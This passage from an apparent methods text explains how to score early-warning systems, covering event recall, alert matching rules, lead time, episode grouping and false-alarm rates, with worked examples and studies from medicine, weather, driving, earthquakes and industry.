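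The system missed 44% of the episodes at the chosen threshold, although its AUROC of 0.921 suggests that it is very accurate. The result for dialysis is more encouraging, and it illustrates an advantage of counting events. Event recall by itself treats a mild, brief injury and a fatal one alike, but an analyst can divide the events by severity and see which ones the system misses.

Tomašev and colleagues chose the threshold to give a set precision per time step, with about two false alerts for every true one. Uncertainty about when kidney injury begins also affects their figures, because an alert one day before the diagnosis counts as a success.

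### Matching alerts to events

Göber calls matching warnings with observations the major issue in checking warnings. The formula above uses the most generous common rule, under which any alert in the window counts, even if it has already been matched with other events. The choice of rule matters a great deal when one alert lasts a long time, but makes no difference when events are far apart and alerts are short.

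Suppose that two events, each lasting one day, occur on days 20 and 28. Their warning windows are days 13–17 and 21–25. A system raises an alert on day 16 and keeps it active through day 22. If any alert in the window counts, the system has warned of both events, because the alert covers days 16–17 of the first window and days 21–22 of the second. Under one-to-one matching, each alert episode can be matched with at most one event, and each event with at most one episode. The seven-day alert is a single episode, so the system has warned of only one of the two events.

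| Matching rule | Event on day 20 | Event on day 28 | Event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert in the window | warned | warned | 2 of 2 |
| One-to-one | warned | missed | 1 of 2 |

Event recall can depend on whether the analyst removes ineligible days before or after grouping alerts into episodes. If the analyst first removes day 20, because an event is under way, the long alert may split into two episodes, days 16–19 and days 21–22. One-to-one matching then gives the system credit for both events instead of one. A study that uses one-to-one matching therefore has to explain how it forms episodes and when it removes ineligible days.

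Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, report both rules for the same detectors. They tested intrusion detectors for an industrial control system, using data from a test rig with a simulated chemical reactor. The attacker carried out 32 separate actions in four campaigns, and the tests covered the last three, which contain 9, 6 and 11 actions. Because the task was detection, an alarm only had to overlap with an attack to earn credit, not precede it, but the matching problem is the same.

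One detector combined computer activity, network traffic and measurements of the physical process. Its event recall was 0.963 when any overlap with an alarm counted as a detection, but only 0.123 with one-to-one matching. The scores differed because the detector was in alarm almost continuously, with an average of only 1.3 alarm episodes per test, the longest lasting 3.8 hours. Ozbek and colleagues had set the threshold so that about 1.4% of normal time in the calibration data would trigger an alarm, but in the tests the detector was in alarm for 93–95% of the time outside attacks. Some of those alarms may reflect the lasting effects of earlier attacks, so they aren't all clearly false, but an operator could not have used them to tell when an attack was happening.

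The low figure of 0.123 equals the average recall of a detector that gets credit for exactly one attack in each campaign, (1/9 + 1/6 + 1/11) / 3. One-to-one recall can never exceed the number of alarm episodes divided by the number of events, so here it mainly reflects how few episodes there were, rather than whether the detector responded to the individual attacks. Ozbek and colleagues present one-to-one matching as a conservative check that exposes very long alarms, and don't recommend it as a universal definition.

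The better rule depends on how recipients respond to an alert. If they keep a precaution in place until the alert ends, such as closing a road, one long alert can protect them from two events. If each event needs its own response, such as a second dose of a drug, a continuing alert gives them no reason to act again, and one-to-one matching is more accurate. One-to-one matching can also penalize interrupted warnings too heavily. If a system alerts on days 13 and 16 before an event on day 20, it may have produced two episodes for one event. The second is left unmatched, although calling it a false alarm would be odd.

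Two warning windows can also overlap, so that a single day's alert falls in both. This happens when the onsets are no more than M − W apart (four days in the timeline). If events began on days 20 and 23, an alert on day 17 would come three days before the first and six days before the second. The analyst can count the alert for both events, assign it to the earlier one, or treat the two as a single event. The problem doesn't arise if the required event-free gap is at least M − W, because the gap rule has already merged events that close together.

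### Late warnings and near misses

A warning that just misses the window may still have some value. Göber describes a two-hour storm with a warning that starts an hour late and continues for two hours after the storm ends. Hourly scoring gives one hit, one miss and two false alarms. Event scoring can treat the warning as a miss because it came too late, or as a hit because it was still useful to people during the second hour.

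This choice can determine whether a weather service appears to be improving. Göber compares German thunderstorm warnings from the summers of 2003 and 2008, checking them against lightning measurements in each county.

| Per 100 thunderstorm events | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Warned in time | 83 | 69 |
| Warned late | 7 | 24 |
| Not warned | 10 | 7 |
| Event recall if late warnings are misses | 83% | 69% |
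| Event recall if late warnings are hits | 90% | 93% |

The service got clearly worse under one rule and slightly better under the other. The stricter rule is the natural one for an early warning system, but counting late warnings separately is useful under either rule, because a late warning needs a different remedy from a storm that forecasters missed entirely.

Dimitrovski and colleagues use a similar middle category for alerts. They add two days on each side of the warning window, so for an event on day d with a window from d − 7 to d − 3, the near-miss zone is

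[d − 9, d − 8] and [d − 2, d − 1]

An alert is valid if it falls in any warning window, a near miss if it falls only in a near-miss zone, and a strict false alert otherwise. A near miss does not count towards event recall. In the timeline, an alert on day 18 would be a near miss for event 1, because it comes only two days before the event. B's alerts on days 30 and 31 are strict false alerts, because event 2's near-miss zone doesn't begin until day 36.

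The argument for the near-miss zone is that the onsets come from treatment records and could easily be a day or two out. But a late near miss is worse than an early one, because an alert one day ahead leaves too little time to act, while an alert nine days ahead may only mean that the grower has to wait. The zone also makes false alarms look rarer. It gives each event nine days on which an alert can't be a strict false alert, or up to 72 days for the eight events in the test year. The grower still has to deal with an alert on any of those days. Dimitrovski and colleagues don't report near misses separately, so readers can't work out how many alerts the zone kept out of the false-alert count.

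### Alerts that never stop

A system that alerts all the time has the highest event recall that the data allows. In the timeline, it would raise 100 alerts and warn of all four events. Weiss and Hirsh tested a version of this strategy on the telephone data by predicting a failure every 20 seconds. It achieved the maximum possible recall of 63%, with a precision of 3%.

The German storm warnings of 2003 were a milder case. Out of every 100 events, 83 had a timely warning, but for 79 of those 83 the warning lasted far too long, with at least three consecutive hours without lightning. There were also 178 false alarms for every 100 storms. By 2008 the overlong warnings had fallen to 19 and the false alarms to 91. Timely event recall was higher in 2003, however, so that measure alone would favour the earlier, much less precise warnings.

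One-to-one matching prevents a single endless alert from being credited with every event, but a simple timer can still achieve full event recall. Suppose a system ignores its data and raises an alert every fifth day, on days 5, 10, 15 and so on up to day 100. Every warning window in the timeline is five days long, so each contains exactly one of these alerts. The timer warns of all four events under either matching rule, using 20 short alerts, only four more than System A raises. In general, an alert every M − W + 1 time steps is enough to hit every complete warning window. Weiss and Hirsh therefore paired event recall with a precision measure that counts each event only once and discounts false predictions that come close together. Only a second measure of this kind reveals the timer's weakness, which is that 16 of its 20 alerts fall outside every warning window.

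## Measuring lead time

Event recall gives the same credit to a warning three days ahead as to one seven days ahead. Lead time measures the difference. If event i begins at time dᵢ, and the first alert in its warning window comes at time aᵢ, then

lead time of event i = dᵢ − aᵢ

A missed event has no lead time. The timeline gives these values:

| System | Event 1 (onset day 20) | Event 2 (onset day 45) | Event 3 (onset day 70) | Event 4 (onset day 95) | Mean |
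|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 − 14 = 6 | 45 − 40 = 5 | 70 − 64 = 6 | missed | 5.7 |
| C | 20 − 13 = 7 | 45 − 38 = 7 | missed | missed | 7.0 |

Some papers use the term differently. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* (Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues, 2021) uses "lead time" to mean the minimum lead, which is the shortest notice that still allows an effective response, rather than the notice a system gave.

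### Why an average can mislead

C has the longer mean lead time, but the mean covers only the events that each system caught. If B had also raised an alert on day 92, three days before event 4, it would have warned of all four events in time, but its mean lead time would have fallen from 5.7 days to 5.0. This bias matters most when some events build up slowly. These are often easier to catch and give more notice, so a system that alerts only in the easy cases can have a long mean lead time. An analyst can remove the bias by comparing the systems only on events that both caught. On events 1 and 2, C's mean lead time is 7 days and B's is 5.5, so C does warn earlier of those two. The comparison ignores event 3, which only B caught.

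The warning window also limits lead time to M days, because alerts more than M days before an event don't count. Both of C's lead times are at this limit of seven days. A system that had been alerting continuously since day 8 would also get seven days for event 1, so a lead time at the limit means "seven days or more". Because the limit depends on M, lead times from studies with different values of M are not comparable.

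Raising M doesn't solve the problem. If M were 15 days, the window for event 2 would open on day 30, and B's false alarm on days 30–31 would count as a valid warning with a lead of 15 days. B's mean lead time would rise to 9 days and overtake C's, although neither system had changed. It is safer to keep M at a length that suits the recipients and report how many lead times equal M.

A system also keeps its full lead time if it withdraws the alert before the event, as B does each time. For recipients who would stand down when the alert goes out, an analyst can measure a sustained lead time instead:

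sustained lead time = dᵢ − (first day in the window of the unbroken run of alerts that includes day dᵢ − W)

B has no sustained lead time for any event, while C still has lead times of 7 and 7. Real scores often move back and forth across the threshold, so this measure needs a rule for how short a gap to ignore.

Finally, an alert can fall in the window by luck, and such alerts tend to have fairly long lead times. A single alert at a random time in the window has an average lead time of (M + W) / 2, or five days in the timeline. The timer that alerts every fifth day regardless of the data has a lead time of exactly five days for each of the four events. B's mean of 5.7 days is therefore weak evidence that B can predict events until someone compares it with the lead times of randomly timed alarms.

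### Including the missed events

The fullest remedy is to report every lead time along with the misses, which gives 6, 6 and 5 days and one miss for B, and 7 and 7 days and two misses for C. With hundreds of events, a histogram with a separate bar for misses serves the same purpose. The median depends heavily on whether it includes the misses. Over caught events only, it is 6 days for B and 7 for C. If each miss is counted as zero, it is 5.5 days for B and 3.5 for C.

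Another remedy is to calculate event recall for several required leads:

recall at required lead L = (events with a valid alert at least L before onset) / (all events)

| Required lead | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 days | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 days | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 7 days | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Recipients who need up to five days' warning should choose B, and those who need a full week should choose C. With this table, the analyst doesn't have to decide what an extra day is worth, because readers can use the row that matches their needs.

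If a single number is necessary, effective lead time gives every missed event a lead of zero:

effective lead time = (sum of the lead times of all caught events) / (number of all events)

This equals event recall multiplied by the mean lead time of the caught events. It is also the area under the curve of recall against required lead. With daily steps, that area is the sum of the recall values for L = 1, 2, …, M. For B, the sum is 5 × 0.75 + 0.50 + 0 = 4.25 days.

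| Measure | B | C | Five-day timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event recall | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mean lead time of caught events | 5.7 days | 7.0 days | 5.0 days |
| Effective lead time | 4.25 days | 3.5 days | 5.0 days |
| Effective lead time beyond the three-day minimum | 2.0 days | 2.0 days | 2.0 days |

C ranks above B if the analyst lists or averages only the lead times of caught events, but B ranks above C on effective lead time. The timer scores higher than both on effective lead time because that measure, like event recall, doesn't count false alarms. Effective lead time is therefore a fair comparison only between systems with similar false-alarm rates.

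The last row of the table shows another weakness of effective lead time, which gives every day equal weight, including the three days that recipients need to respond. If the analyst counts only the time beyond those three days, all three systems tie at two days. B's advantage therefore depends on how much credit the analyst gives a warning that leaves just enough time to respond.

### Seconds of warning in cars

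A system can have a long typical lead time and still give very few useful warnings. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict when a driver will take control back from a driver-assistance system. Their recordings of everyday driving include 1,793 takeovers. At each step, a model uses the previous five seconds of data to predict whether a takeover will come within the next three. They set the threshold to allow one false alarm per hour of driving, counting as a false alarm any three-second stretch that crosses the threshold without a takeover.

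The table gives event recall on the test drives. The first two models receive data on how the driver uses the pedals and steering wheel. The third does not, and its predictions count as correct only if they come at least a second before the driver begins to act.

| Required lead | Vehicle signals | Vehicle signals and driver's posture | Same, with the driver's actions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 27.7% | 2.2% |
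| 1 second | 27.7% | 27.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 seconds | 24.0% | 21.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 seconds | 12.4% | 11.5% | 0% |

For the model in the first column, requiring one second of lead time barely reduces recall, but raising the requirement from one second to three cuts recall by more than half. Its median lead time was 3.0 seconds, but that median covers only caught events and is the maximum possible value. Its effective lead time, estimated from the recall figures, is much lower, between 0.64 and 0.80 seconds, because the model missed 72% of the takeovers.

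Much of the lead time in the first two columns comes from the choice of onset. Wang and colleagues date a takeover to the moment the assistance switches off, but the driver has usually started to brake, accelerate or steer before then. They therefore call this task early detection, and use "anticipation" only for the version in which those actions are hidden. In that version, the better of two models caught about two of 92 takeovers. The median lead time for those two was 2.25 seconds, which could look useful if reported without the recall.

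The ranking of the first two models also depends on the metric. Adding the driver's posture raised AUPRC from 0.479 to 0.514, but at one false alarm per hour the model with posture had slightly lower recall at every required lead time. These gaps amount to only a few takeovers, too few to show that either model is better. At two false alarms per hour, the model with posture caught more takeovers.

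*Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same group, uses effective lead time directly. It presents TriDrive, a system that combines data on the driver, the vehicle and the road to warn inattentive drivers. In an offline test, human raters watched recorded clips and marked when hazardous events began. An alert counted as a detection if it came between 10 seconds before the onset and 3 seconds after it. Effective lead time was the onset time minus the time of the first alert, averaged over all events, with undetected events counted as zero.

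Wang and colleagues compared a version of TriDrive that uses forecasts with a baseline trained to reproduce the attention warnings of openpilot, an existing driver-assistance program. In manual driving, the forecasting version detected 23% of events, weighted to represent all the driving in the test, and the baseline detected practically none. The forecasting version's effective lead time was 0.14 seconds lower. Since the baseline detected so few events, its effective lead time must have been about zero, so the forecasting version's was negative. This implies that the forecasting version's detections came on average about 0.6 seconds after the onset (0.139 / 0.233). In all four comparisons that the paper reports for manual driving, the system with the higher recall has the lower effective lead time.

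Wang and colleagues treat these results as descriptive because there were only 20 events, but the results still illustrate a flaw in the measure. If late detections count as negative and misses as zero, a system that never alerts scores better than one that alerts half a second late. An analyst can avoid this by crediting only alerts before the onset, as in the timeline, and reporting late ones separately.

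People's impressions of timing may also differ from measured lead time. When 14 drivers compared the version of TriDrive installed in their cars with openpilot's own monitoring, they rated TriDrive's warnings 2.67 points higher for timeliness on a seven-point scale. In the offline test, that version had shown no gain in effective lead time over the baseline. The two comparisons used different drives and slightly different baselines, so the results don't contradict each other, but timeliness ratings can't replace measurements of lead time.

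### Choosing the minimum lead

Recall at a required lead is only useful if the requirement is realistic. The minimum lead has to cover everything between the alert and the end of the protective action:

W = delivery time + decision time + action time

Delivery time ends when a person notices the alert, not when a device receives it. Decision time covers checking the alert and choosing a response. Action time covers the response itself, including any delay before it takes effect. The three days in the timeline might be one day before anyone reads the alert, half a day to decide and a day and a half to do the work. If a machine responds, decision time is almost zero, so in a fusion reactor the deadline depends mainly on how fast the protective equipment works.

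These times vary, so setting W to the average response time would leave many responses unfinished when the event begins. If the analyst knows the distribution of response times, a better measure is the expected share of events with enough time to respond:

expected share = (sum of F(lead time) over all caught events) / (number of all events)

where F(x) is the probability that a response takes no longer than x. Suppose that half of all responses take three days and half take six. B's two six-day warnings are then always early enough and its five-day warning is early enough half the time, giving 2.5 / 4 = 63%. C gets 2 / 4 = 50%.

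Gadhoumi and colleagues base both ends of the window on how a hospital works. They call an alarm "actionable" if it comes within a nursing shift of the event, and "intervenable" if it leaves enough time for an intervention to work. They applied these criteria to the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), a forerunner of NEWS, in intensive-care patients. The events were code blues, emergency calls for a cardiac arrest or a similar crisis. They used a 12-hour window, the length of a typical US nursing shift, and varied its end from zero to six hours before the event.

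When any alarm during the stay counted, a MEWS threshold of 4 caught 97% of the patients who had a code blue. When only alarms in the last 12 hours counted, it caught 87%. The difference comes from patients whose only alarms came too early to act on.

Gadhoumi and colleagues found that recall did not change significantly as the required lead rose from zero to six hours. It is hard to tell whether this shows very early warning, because they kept the window 12 hours long. A required lead of six hours therefore moved the window to between 18 and 6 hours before the event, so alarms that had been too early became valid and could replace those that were now too late. Patients with a code blue had an alarm about every 1.7 hours on average, and most of their alarms came before the window, so a 12-hour window had a good chance of containing one wherever it was. If the window had always started 12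 hours before the event, recall could only have fallen or stayed level. That measure would be more useful because it would show how many of the same warnings were still early enough.

Moving the window can also change which cases the analyst scores. In the MEWS study, patients whose stay was shorter than the required lead plus 12 hours dropped out of the analysis, including 38 at a lead of six hours. *Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predictions from bedside monitors, similarly builds the required warning into its labels. A prediction at time T is correct if the outcome occurs between T + G and T + G + H, where G is the gap and H the length of the target period. In the notation of the timeline, W = G and M = G + H. Peng and colleagues warn that the eligible cases and the share of positives can change with G. They keep each patient in the same part of the data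 for every gap, but a fall in performance may still partly reflect a different mix of cases. Scoring one fixed list of events at every required lead avoids this.

### Late alerts as a separate class

An alarm may correctly predict an event but come too late to be useful. Gadhoumi and colleagues divide alarms that precede the event by less than the minimum lead time into two kinds. Some are redundant, because an earlier alarm had already given enough notice. Others are the first alarm since the window opened, so they give short notice. Only the short-notice alarms indicate a timing problem.

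Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026) treat late alerts as a separate category in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, which evaluates Google's earthquake alerts for the magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi, Türkiye, in April 2025. Google funded the study and employs most of its authors. The system uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect an earthquake near its source, then alerts people further away before the strong shaking reaches them. It sends a "Be Aware" notification where it predicts weak shaking and a more intrusive "Take Action" alert where it predicts moderate or stronger shaking.

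Mousavi and colleagues divided the region into cells about 20 km across and weighted each by its population. A cell where the shaking reached the relevant level was timely (TP) if the alert came before the shaking, late (LA) if it came afterwards, and missed (FN) if no alert came. An alerted cell without such shaking was a false alarm (FP). The rates are

timely rate = TP / (TP + LA + FN)

late rate = LA / (TP + LA + FN)

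precision = TP / (TP + LA + FP)

A late alert therefore lowers both the timely rate and precision, but it doesn't count as a false alarm.

| Share of people in the shaken area | "Be Aware" | "Take Action" |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in time | 90% | almost none |
| Late alert | very few | 1% |
| No alert | 9% | 99% |

The "Take Action" alerts failed almost completely. About 8 million people experienced moderate shaking, but the alert could reach only some 117,000 of them, and they would have received it 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking arrived. Separating late alerts from missed ones helps explain why. Most people were in the missed class because the system underestimated the earthquake's magnitude and drew the alert area too small. Faster detection or delivery might have helped if most had been in the late class. Most people in the missed class had received the milder notification.

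The "Be Aware" results look much better, with a median warning of 56 seconds, but this median covers only people in the timely class. It also combines places as different as Istanbul, which had moderate shaking and about 5 seconds of warning, and İzmir, at the edge of the area, which had more than 70 seconds. People farther away get more warning but weaker shaking, so the longest warnings went to those who needed them least. Reporting lead time separately for each level of shaking would show this.

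These lead times are also calculated, and assume that everyone has a working Android phone online. Of the 67,056 users who answered a survey attached to the alert, only 50.5% said it came before the shaking, while 26.9% said it came during the shaking and 22.6% afterwards. The respondents chose to take part and may have misjudged the order of events, which Mousavi and colleagues consider the main reason for the gap. But delivery time may explain some of it. Most alerts reached the phone within 0.1 seconds, but "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification that a user can easily notice late. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that it would not have woken most people at night, although each phone's calculated lead time would have been the same.

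## Grouping alerts into episodes and counting false alarms

Event recall and lead time do not measure false alarms, so an evaluation has to count them separately. The analyst must first decide which alerts to group together, because the same warning on two consecutive days is in effect one warning. Dimitrovski and colleagues, for example, group their vineyard models' daily alerts into episodes.

### From alerts to episodes

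Five settings turn a series of scores into alert episodes:

1. Threshold: a time step is an alert if its score is at or above the threshold.
2. Persistence: the score must stay at or above the threshold for k steps in a row, so the first alert comes on the kth step.
3. Reset after an event: the system ignores alerts during an event and for a set time afterwards, and any episode in progress ends at the onset.
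4. Merging gap: two alerts belong to the same episode if no more than a set number of quiet steps separate them.
5. Silencing: after an alert, the system ignores all further alerts for a set time.

Merging and silencing repeated alerts give different counts when a score stays high for a long time. If it stays high for 30 hours, merging produces one episode. Silencing for eight hours after each alert produces four alerts, at hours 0, 8, 16 and 24, because the system alerts again each time the silence ends.

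In the 100-day timeline, System B alerts on eight days: 14–15, 30–31, 40–41 and 64–65. With a merging gap of two days and no other rule, these form four episodes. Three of them warn of events 1, 2 and 3, and the one on days 30–31 is a false alarm. Other settings give different results from the same eight days:

| Rule applied to B | Episodes | Events warned of | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge across up to 2 quiet days | 4 | 3 | 1 |
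| Merge across up to 8 quiet days | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Require 2 alert days in a row | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Require 3 alert days in a row | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence for 12 days after an alert | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Merging across eight days joins the false alarm to the correct warning on days 40–41, so the false alarm is no longer counted. Merging helps the five-day timer even more. With a merging gap of four days and no reset, its 20 alerts become one episode that covers all four events, so it has no false alarms. A sensible merging gap is the longest pause after which recipients would still see the next alert as part of the same warning.

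The persistence rule, which requires alerts two days in a row, doesn't help B because B's false alarm lasts as long as its correct warnings. The rule only shortens each lead time by a day.

Silencing for 12 days makes B miss event 2, because the false alarm on day 30 keeps B quiet until after day 42. A silence shorter than the warning window can't block a whole window, but it can still delay a warning. In *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), a study of blood-glucose forecasting, an alarm counts if it comes in the hour before a fall to low glucose, and the system waits at least an hour after each alarm before raising another. An alarm 65 minutes before the fall would be false, and the next one could come no earlier than five minutes before the fall.

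The reset rule determines what happens to System A's 16 alerts, which all come during events. If the analyst drops those alerts, A has no false alarms. If the analyst keeps them, they form four episodes that match no warning window. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, count late and duplicate episodes as false alarms when predicting disruptions, which are sudden collapses of the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion device. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), a study of detecting movements with wireless signals, is more lenient and does not count an alarm as false if it comes within a grace interval after an event. Analysts can avoid choosing between these rules by counting late episodes as a separate class, as in the earthquake study.

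### Five different false-alarm rates

Papers use "false-alarm rate" or similar terms for at least five quantities:

| Quantity | Calculation | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negative time steps | false-positive steps / all negative steps | 2 / 80 = 2.5% |
| Share of episodes | false alarms / all alert episodes | 1 / 4 = 25% |
| Rate over time | false alarms / monitored time | 1 per 100 days |
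| Share of event-free patients or runs | those with at least one alert / all of them | not defined for one record |
| Time in alert | time in alert / monitored time | 8 / 100 = 8% |

The same output can look excellent on one of these measures and poor on another. Suppose a hospital monitors 200 patients for 100 hours each and scores them every hour. Ten patients have an event, and the system warns of eight of them with one episode each. It also raises 95 two-hour false alarms, each in a different one of the 190 event-free patients. The table compares it with a second system that catches the same eight events but raises five 38-hour false alarms. For simplicity, the rates per hour and per day cover only the event-free patients, who contribute 19,000 hours, or about 792 patient-days.

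| Quantity | 95 false alarms of 2 hours | 5 false alarms of 38 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negative hours with an alert | 190 / 19,000 = 1% | 190 / 19,000 = 1% |
| Share of episodes that are false | 95 / 103 = 92% | 5 / 13 = 38% |
| False alarms per patient-day | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| Event-free patients ever alerted | 95 / 190 = 50% | 5 / 190 = 3% |

The first system has a specificity of 99%, yet half the event-free patients have a false alarm and 92% of its warnings are wrong. The second system has the same specificity. Its false alarms interrupt staff far less often, but each lasts more than a day and a half.

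The right measure of false alarms depends on the burden an alarm creates. If each new alarm means a visit to the bedside, the number of alarms per unit of time measures the work. If an alarm keeps a road closed, the total time in alert matters more. Recipients can use the share of episodes that are false to judge how far to trust a warning, but that share depends on how common events are, as does precision calculated over time steps.

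The share of patients ever alerted depends on how long the monitoring lasts. If false alarms come at random at a rate of r per day, the expected share after T days is

share ever alerted = 1 − e^(−rT)

If false alarms occur independently and at the same rate in every patient, a rate of 0.1 per patient per day means that about 10% of patients will have had at least one false alarm after one day, and 63% after ten. In practice the share is usually lower, because false alarms tend to cluster in the same patients.

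When runs are short, a low false alarm rate per run can still mean many false alarms per day. In their tokamak study, Koshizuka and Yaguchi set the threshold so that about 1% of normal runs would have an alarm. These runs lasted about 10 seconds at most, so 24 hours of normal operation would contain more than 8,000 of them and produce more than 80 false alarms. They also report false alarms per 24 hours of normal operation, which is more useful for planning a reactor that runs continuously.

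Two false alarm percentages with similar names can differ by about a factor of two. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that, at one threshold, 5.3% of event-free intervals and 10.0% of event-free windows were false alarms. The percentage is higher for windows because each contains several intervals, and one high score makes the whole window a false alarm. Neither figure gives the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

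*Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke* shows how a persistence rule can affect the results. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a coming stroke in the pulse signal from a fingertip sensor, and tested their model on high-risk patients who had no stroke. Their rule required five positive windows in a row for an alert.

| Patients without a stroke | Positive windows | Patients with an alert |
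|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 29% | 17% |
| Emergency department | 14% | 2% |

The 2% false-alarm rate is low partly because the emergency patients had an average of only eight windows each, which gave the five-window rule little chance to produce an alert. Short records also limited how many strokes the rule could catch. In the emergency department, the model flagged 98% of single windows before a stroke, but the five-window rule gave an alert for only 41% of stroke patients. More than half of the stroke patients had fewer than five windows, too few to trigger an alert. A false-alarm rate under a persistence rule should therefore appear beside the recall under the same rule, not the recall for single windows.

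Measuring a different quantity can also reverse the ranking of two models. In *Sparse Incident-Cluster Learning for 12-hour Port Flood Pre-warning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) predicted whether an official flood warning would begin in Liverpool within 12 hours. They scored short windows of water-level data and also merged alerts no more than 30 minutes apart into episodes. The table compares two of their models, each with ten inputs.

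| | Decision trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive windows per day | 37.6 | 24.7 |
| False episodes per day | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Mean length of an episode | 29.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The decision trees had the most false-positive windows of the six models in the main comparison, but the fewest false episodes of the five that Zhang and colleagues replayed in time order. They had fewer false episodes because their alerts lasted so long. If false episodes were as long as the average episode, the trees spent about 14 hours a day in false alert and the logistic regression about 9. An alert that lasts 30 hours is also hard to use as a 12-hour warning, because a single flood warning can make at most 12 of those hours correct.

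### Precision that counts each event once

Precision needs similar care when a system repeats itself. Weiss and Hirsh define three versions for their telephone failures:

simple precision = correct predictions / (correct predictions + false predictions)

normalised precision = events predicted / (events predicted + false predictions)

reduced precision = events predicted / (events predicted + discounted false predictions)

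Simple precision is the usual point-wise measure, and a system can raise it by repeating its correct predictions. Normalised precision prevents this by counting each predicted event once. But it still counts every false prediction, so a false alarm that lasts two days counts twice as much as one that lasts one day.

Reduced precision discounts false predictions that are close together. Weiss and Hirsh treat each prediction as active for the monitoring time M, because the event should occur at some point in that period. The discounted number of false predictions is the total time covered by their active periods, counting overlaps once, divided by M. If two false predictions are M/2 apart, the first covers M and the second adds M/2, so together they count as 1½.

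B's false predictions on days 30 and 31 are each active for seven days. Together they cover eight days, so they count as 8/7 ≈ 1.14 discounted false predictions.

| System | Simple precision | Normalised precision | Reduced precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 / 8 = 0.75 | 3 / 5 = 0.60 | 3 / 4.14 = 0.72 |
| B, alerting on all five useful days before each event it caught | 15 / 17 = 0.88 | 3 / 5 = 0.60 | 3 / 4.14 = 0.72 |
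| C | 10 / 10 = 1.00 | 2 / 2 = 1.00 | 2 / 2 = 1.00 |
| Five-day timer | 4 / 20 = 0.20 | 4 / 20 = 0.20 | 4 / 16.9 = 0.24 |

The second row shows that repeating correct alerts raises only simple precision. The timer scores badly on all three versions.

Reduced precision is a compromise between counting time steps and counting episodes. With a monitoring time of 12 hours, a continuous false alert of 30 hours counts as (30 + 12) / 12 = 3.5 false predictions under reduced precision and as one in an episode count. Reduced precision suits recipients who stay on guard for as long as an alert lasts. An episode count is simpler and suits recipients who respond once and then return to other work.

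### Eight hours of silence in intensive care

Lyu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, built warning systems that update a patient's risk every five minutes. Without a rule to limit repeats, a score that stayed above the threshold for a day would produce 288 alerts. Lyu and colleagues silence the system for 8 hours after each alarm, which reduces the 288 alerts to three. They also silence it for 12 hours after each kidney injury.

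Under these rules, the system can still warn of every later event. An alarm counts if it comes in the 24 hours before an injury, so an eight-hour silence can't cover the whole window. Lyu and colleagues also merge injuries separated by 24 hours or less, so if the 12-hour silence begins when an injury ends, at least 12 hours remain between the end of the silence and the next injury.

The paper measures false alarms in two ways. The first is alarm precision, the share of alarms followed by an injury within 24 hours. The second measures workload by dividing each patient's stay into calendar days and counting as false every alarm on a day with no injury in the next two days. The table compares a neural network with the best set of decision trees, each at the threshold where it catches 80% of injuries.

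| | Neural network | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm precision | 49.3% | 49.2% |
| False alarms per event-free patient-day | 0.88 | 0.74 |

Precision and the workload figure can disagree because they are based on different definitions of a false alarm. An alarm 30 hours before an injury lowers precision but doesn't usually count as a false alarm in the workload figure. The gap in workload may also be due to chance, since the neural network's figure varied by about 0.28 between repeats of the experiment.

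At 0.74 false alarms per patient-day, a 20-bed unit with no kidney injuries would have about 15 false alarms a day. The silencing rule allows up to three alarms per patient per day, so this is about a quarter of the maximum. The precision of 49% is hard to apply elsewhere, because about half of the patients in this data had a kidney injury.

### Credit only for new alerts in the operating room

In *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, Zhao (2026) studied warnings of low blood pressure during surgery. The system decides every five minutes whether to alert, and only a new activation, meaning a change from no alert to alert, can count as catching an episode of low pressure. Each activation matches at most one episode, which must begin 1 to 15 minutes later. A gap in the data resets the system, so an alert that continues after the gap counts as a new activation.

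Zhao compared three alerting rules. The first alerts whenever the score crosses the threshold, and the second requires two high scores in a row. The third, called hysteresis, keeps an alert on until the score falls below half the threshold, so that small fluctuations don't switch it on and off. For each rule, Zhao used validation data to choose the threshold with the highest recall among those that gave no more than 0.25 false alarms per hour. The table gives the results on new patients for a trained model and for a simple baseline that assumes the pressure will stay the same.

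| Score and rule | Event recall | Precision | False alarms per hour | All alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, single crossing | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Model, single crossing | 13.4% | 9.7% | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Model, two in a row | 16.3% | 14.3% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Model, hysteresis | 13.8% | 11.7% | 0.19 | 0.45 |

The baseline has by far the lowest false-alarm rate, about one in 33 hours, but it gives advance warning of almost no episodes. Its score rises only once the pressure is already low, so more than 90% of its alerts come during an episode or repeat an earlier warning. Zhao counts such alerts separately from false alarms but includes them in the precision. A reader who saw neither the last column nor the precision could mistake the baseline for the best system. The model has the same problem to a lesser degree, since staff would receive about three times as many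 alerts as its 0.16 false alarms per hour.

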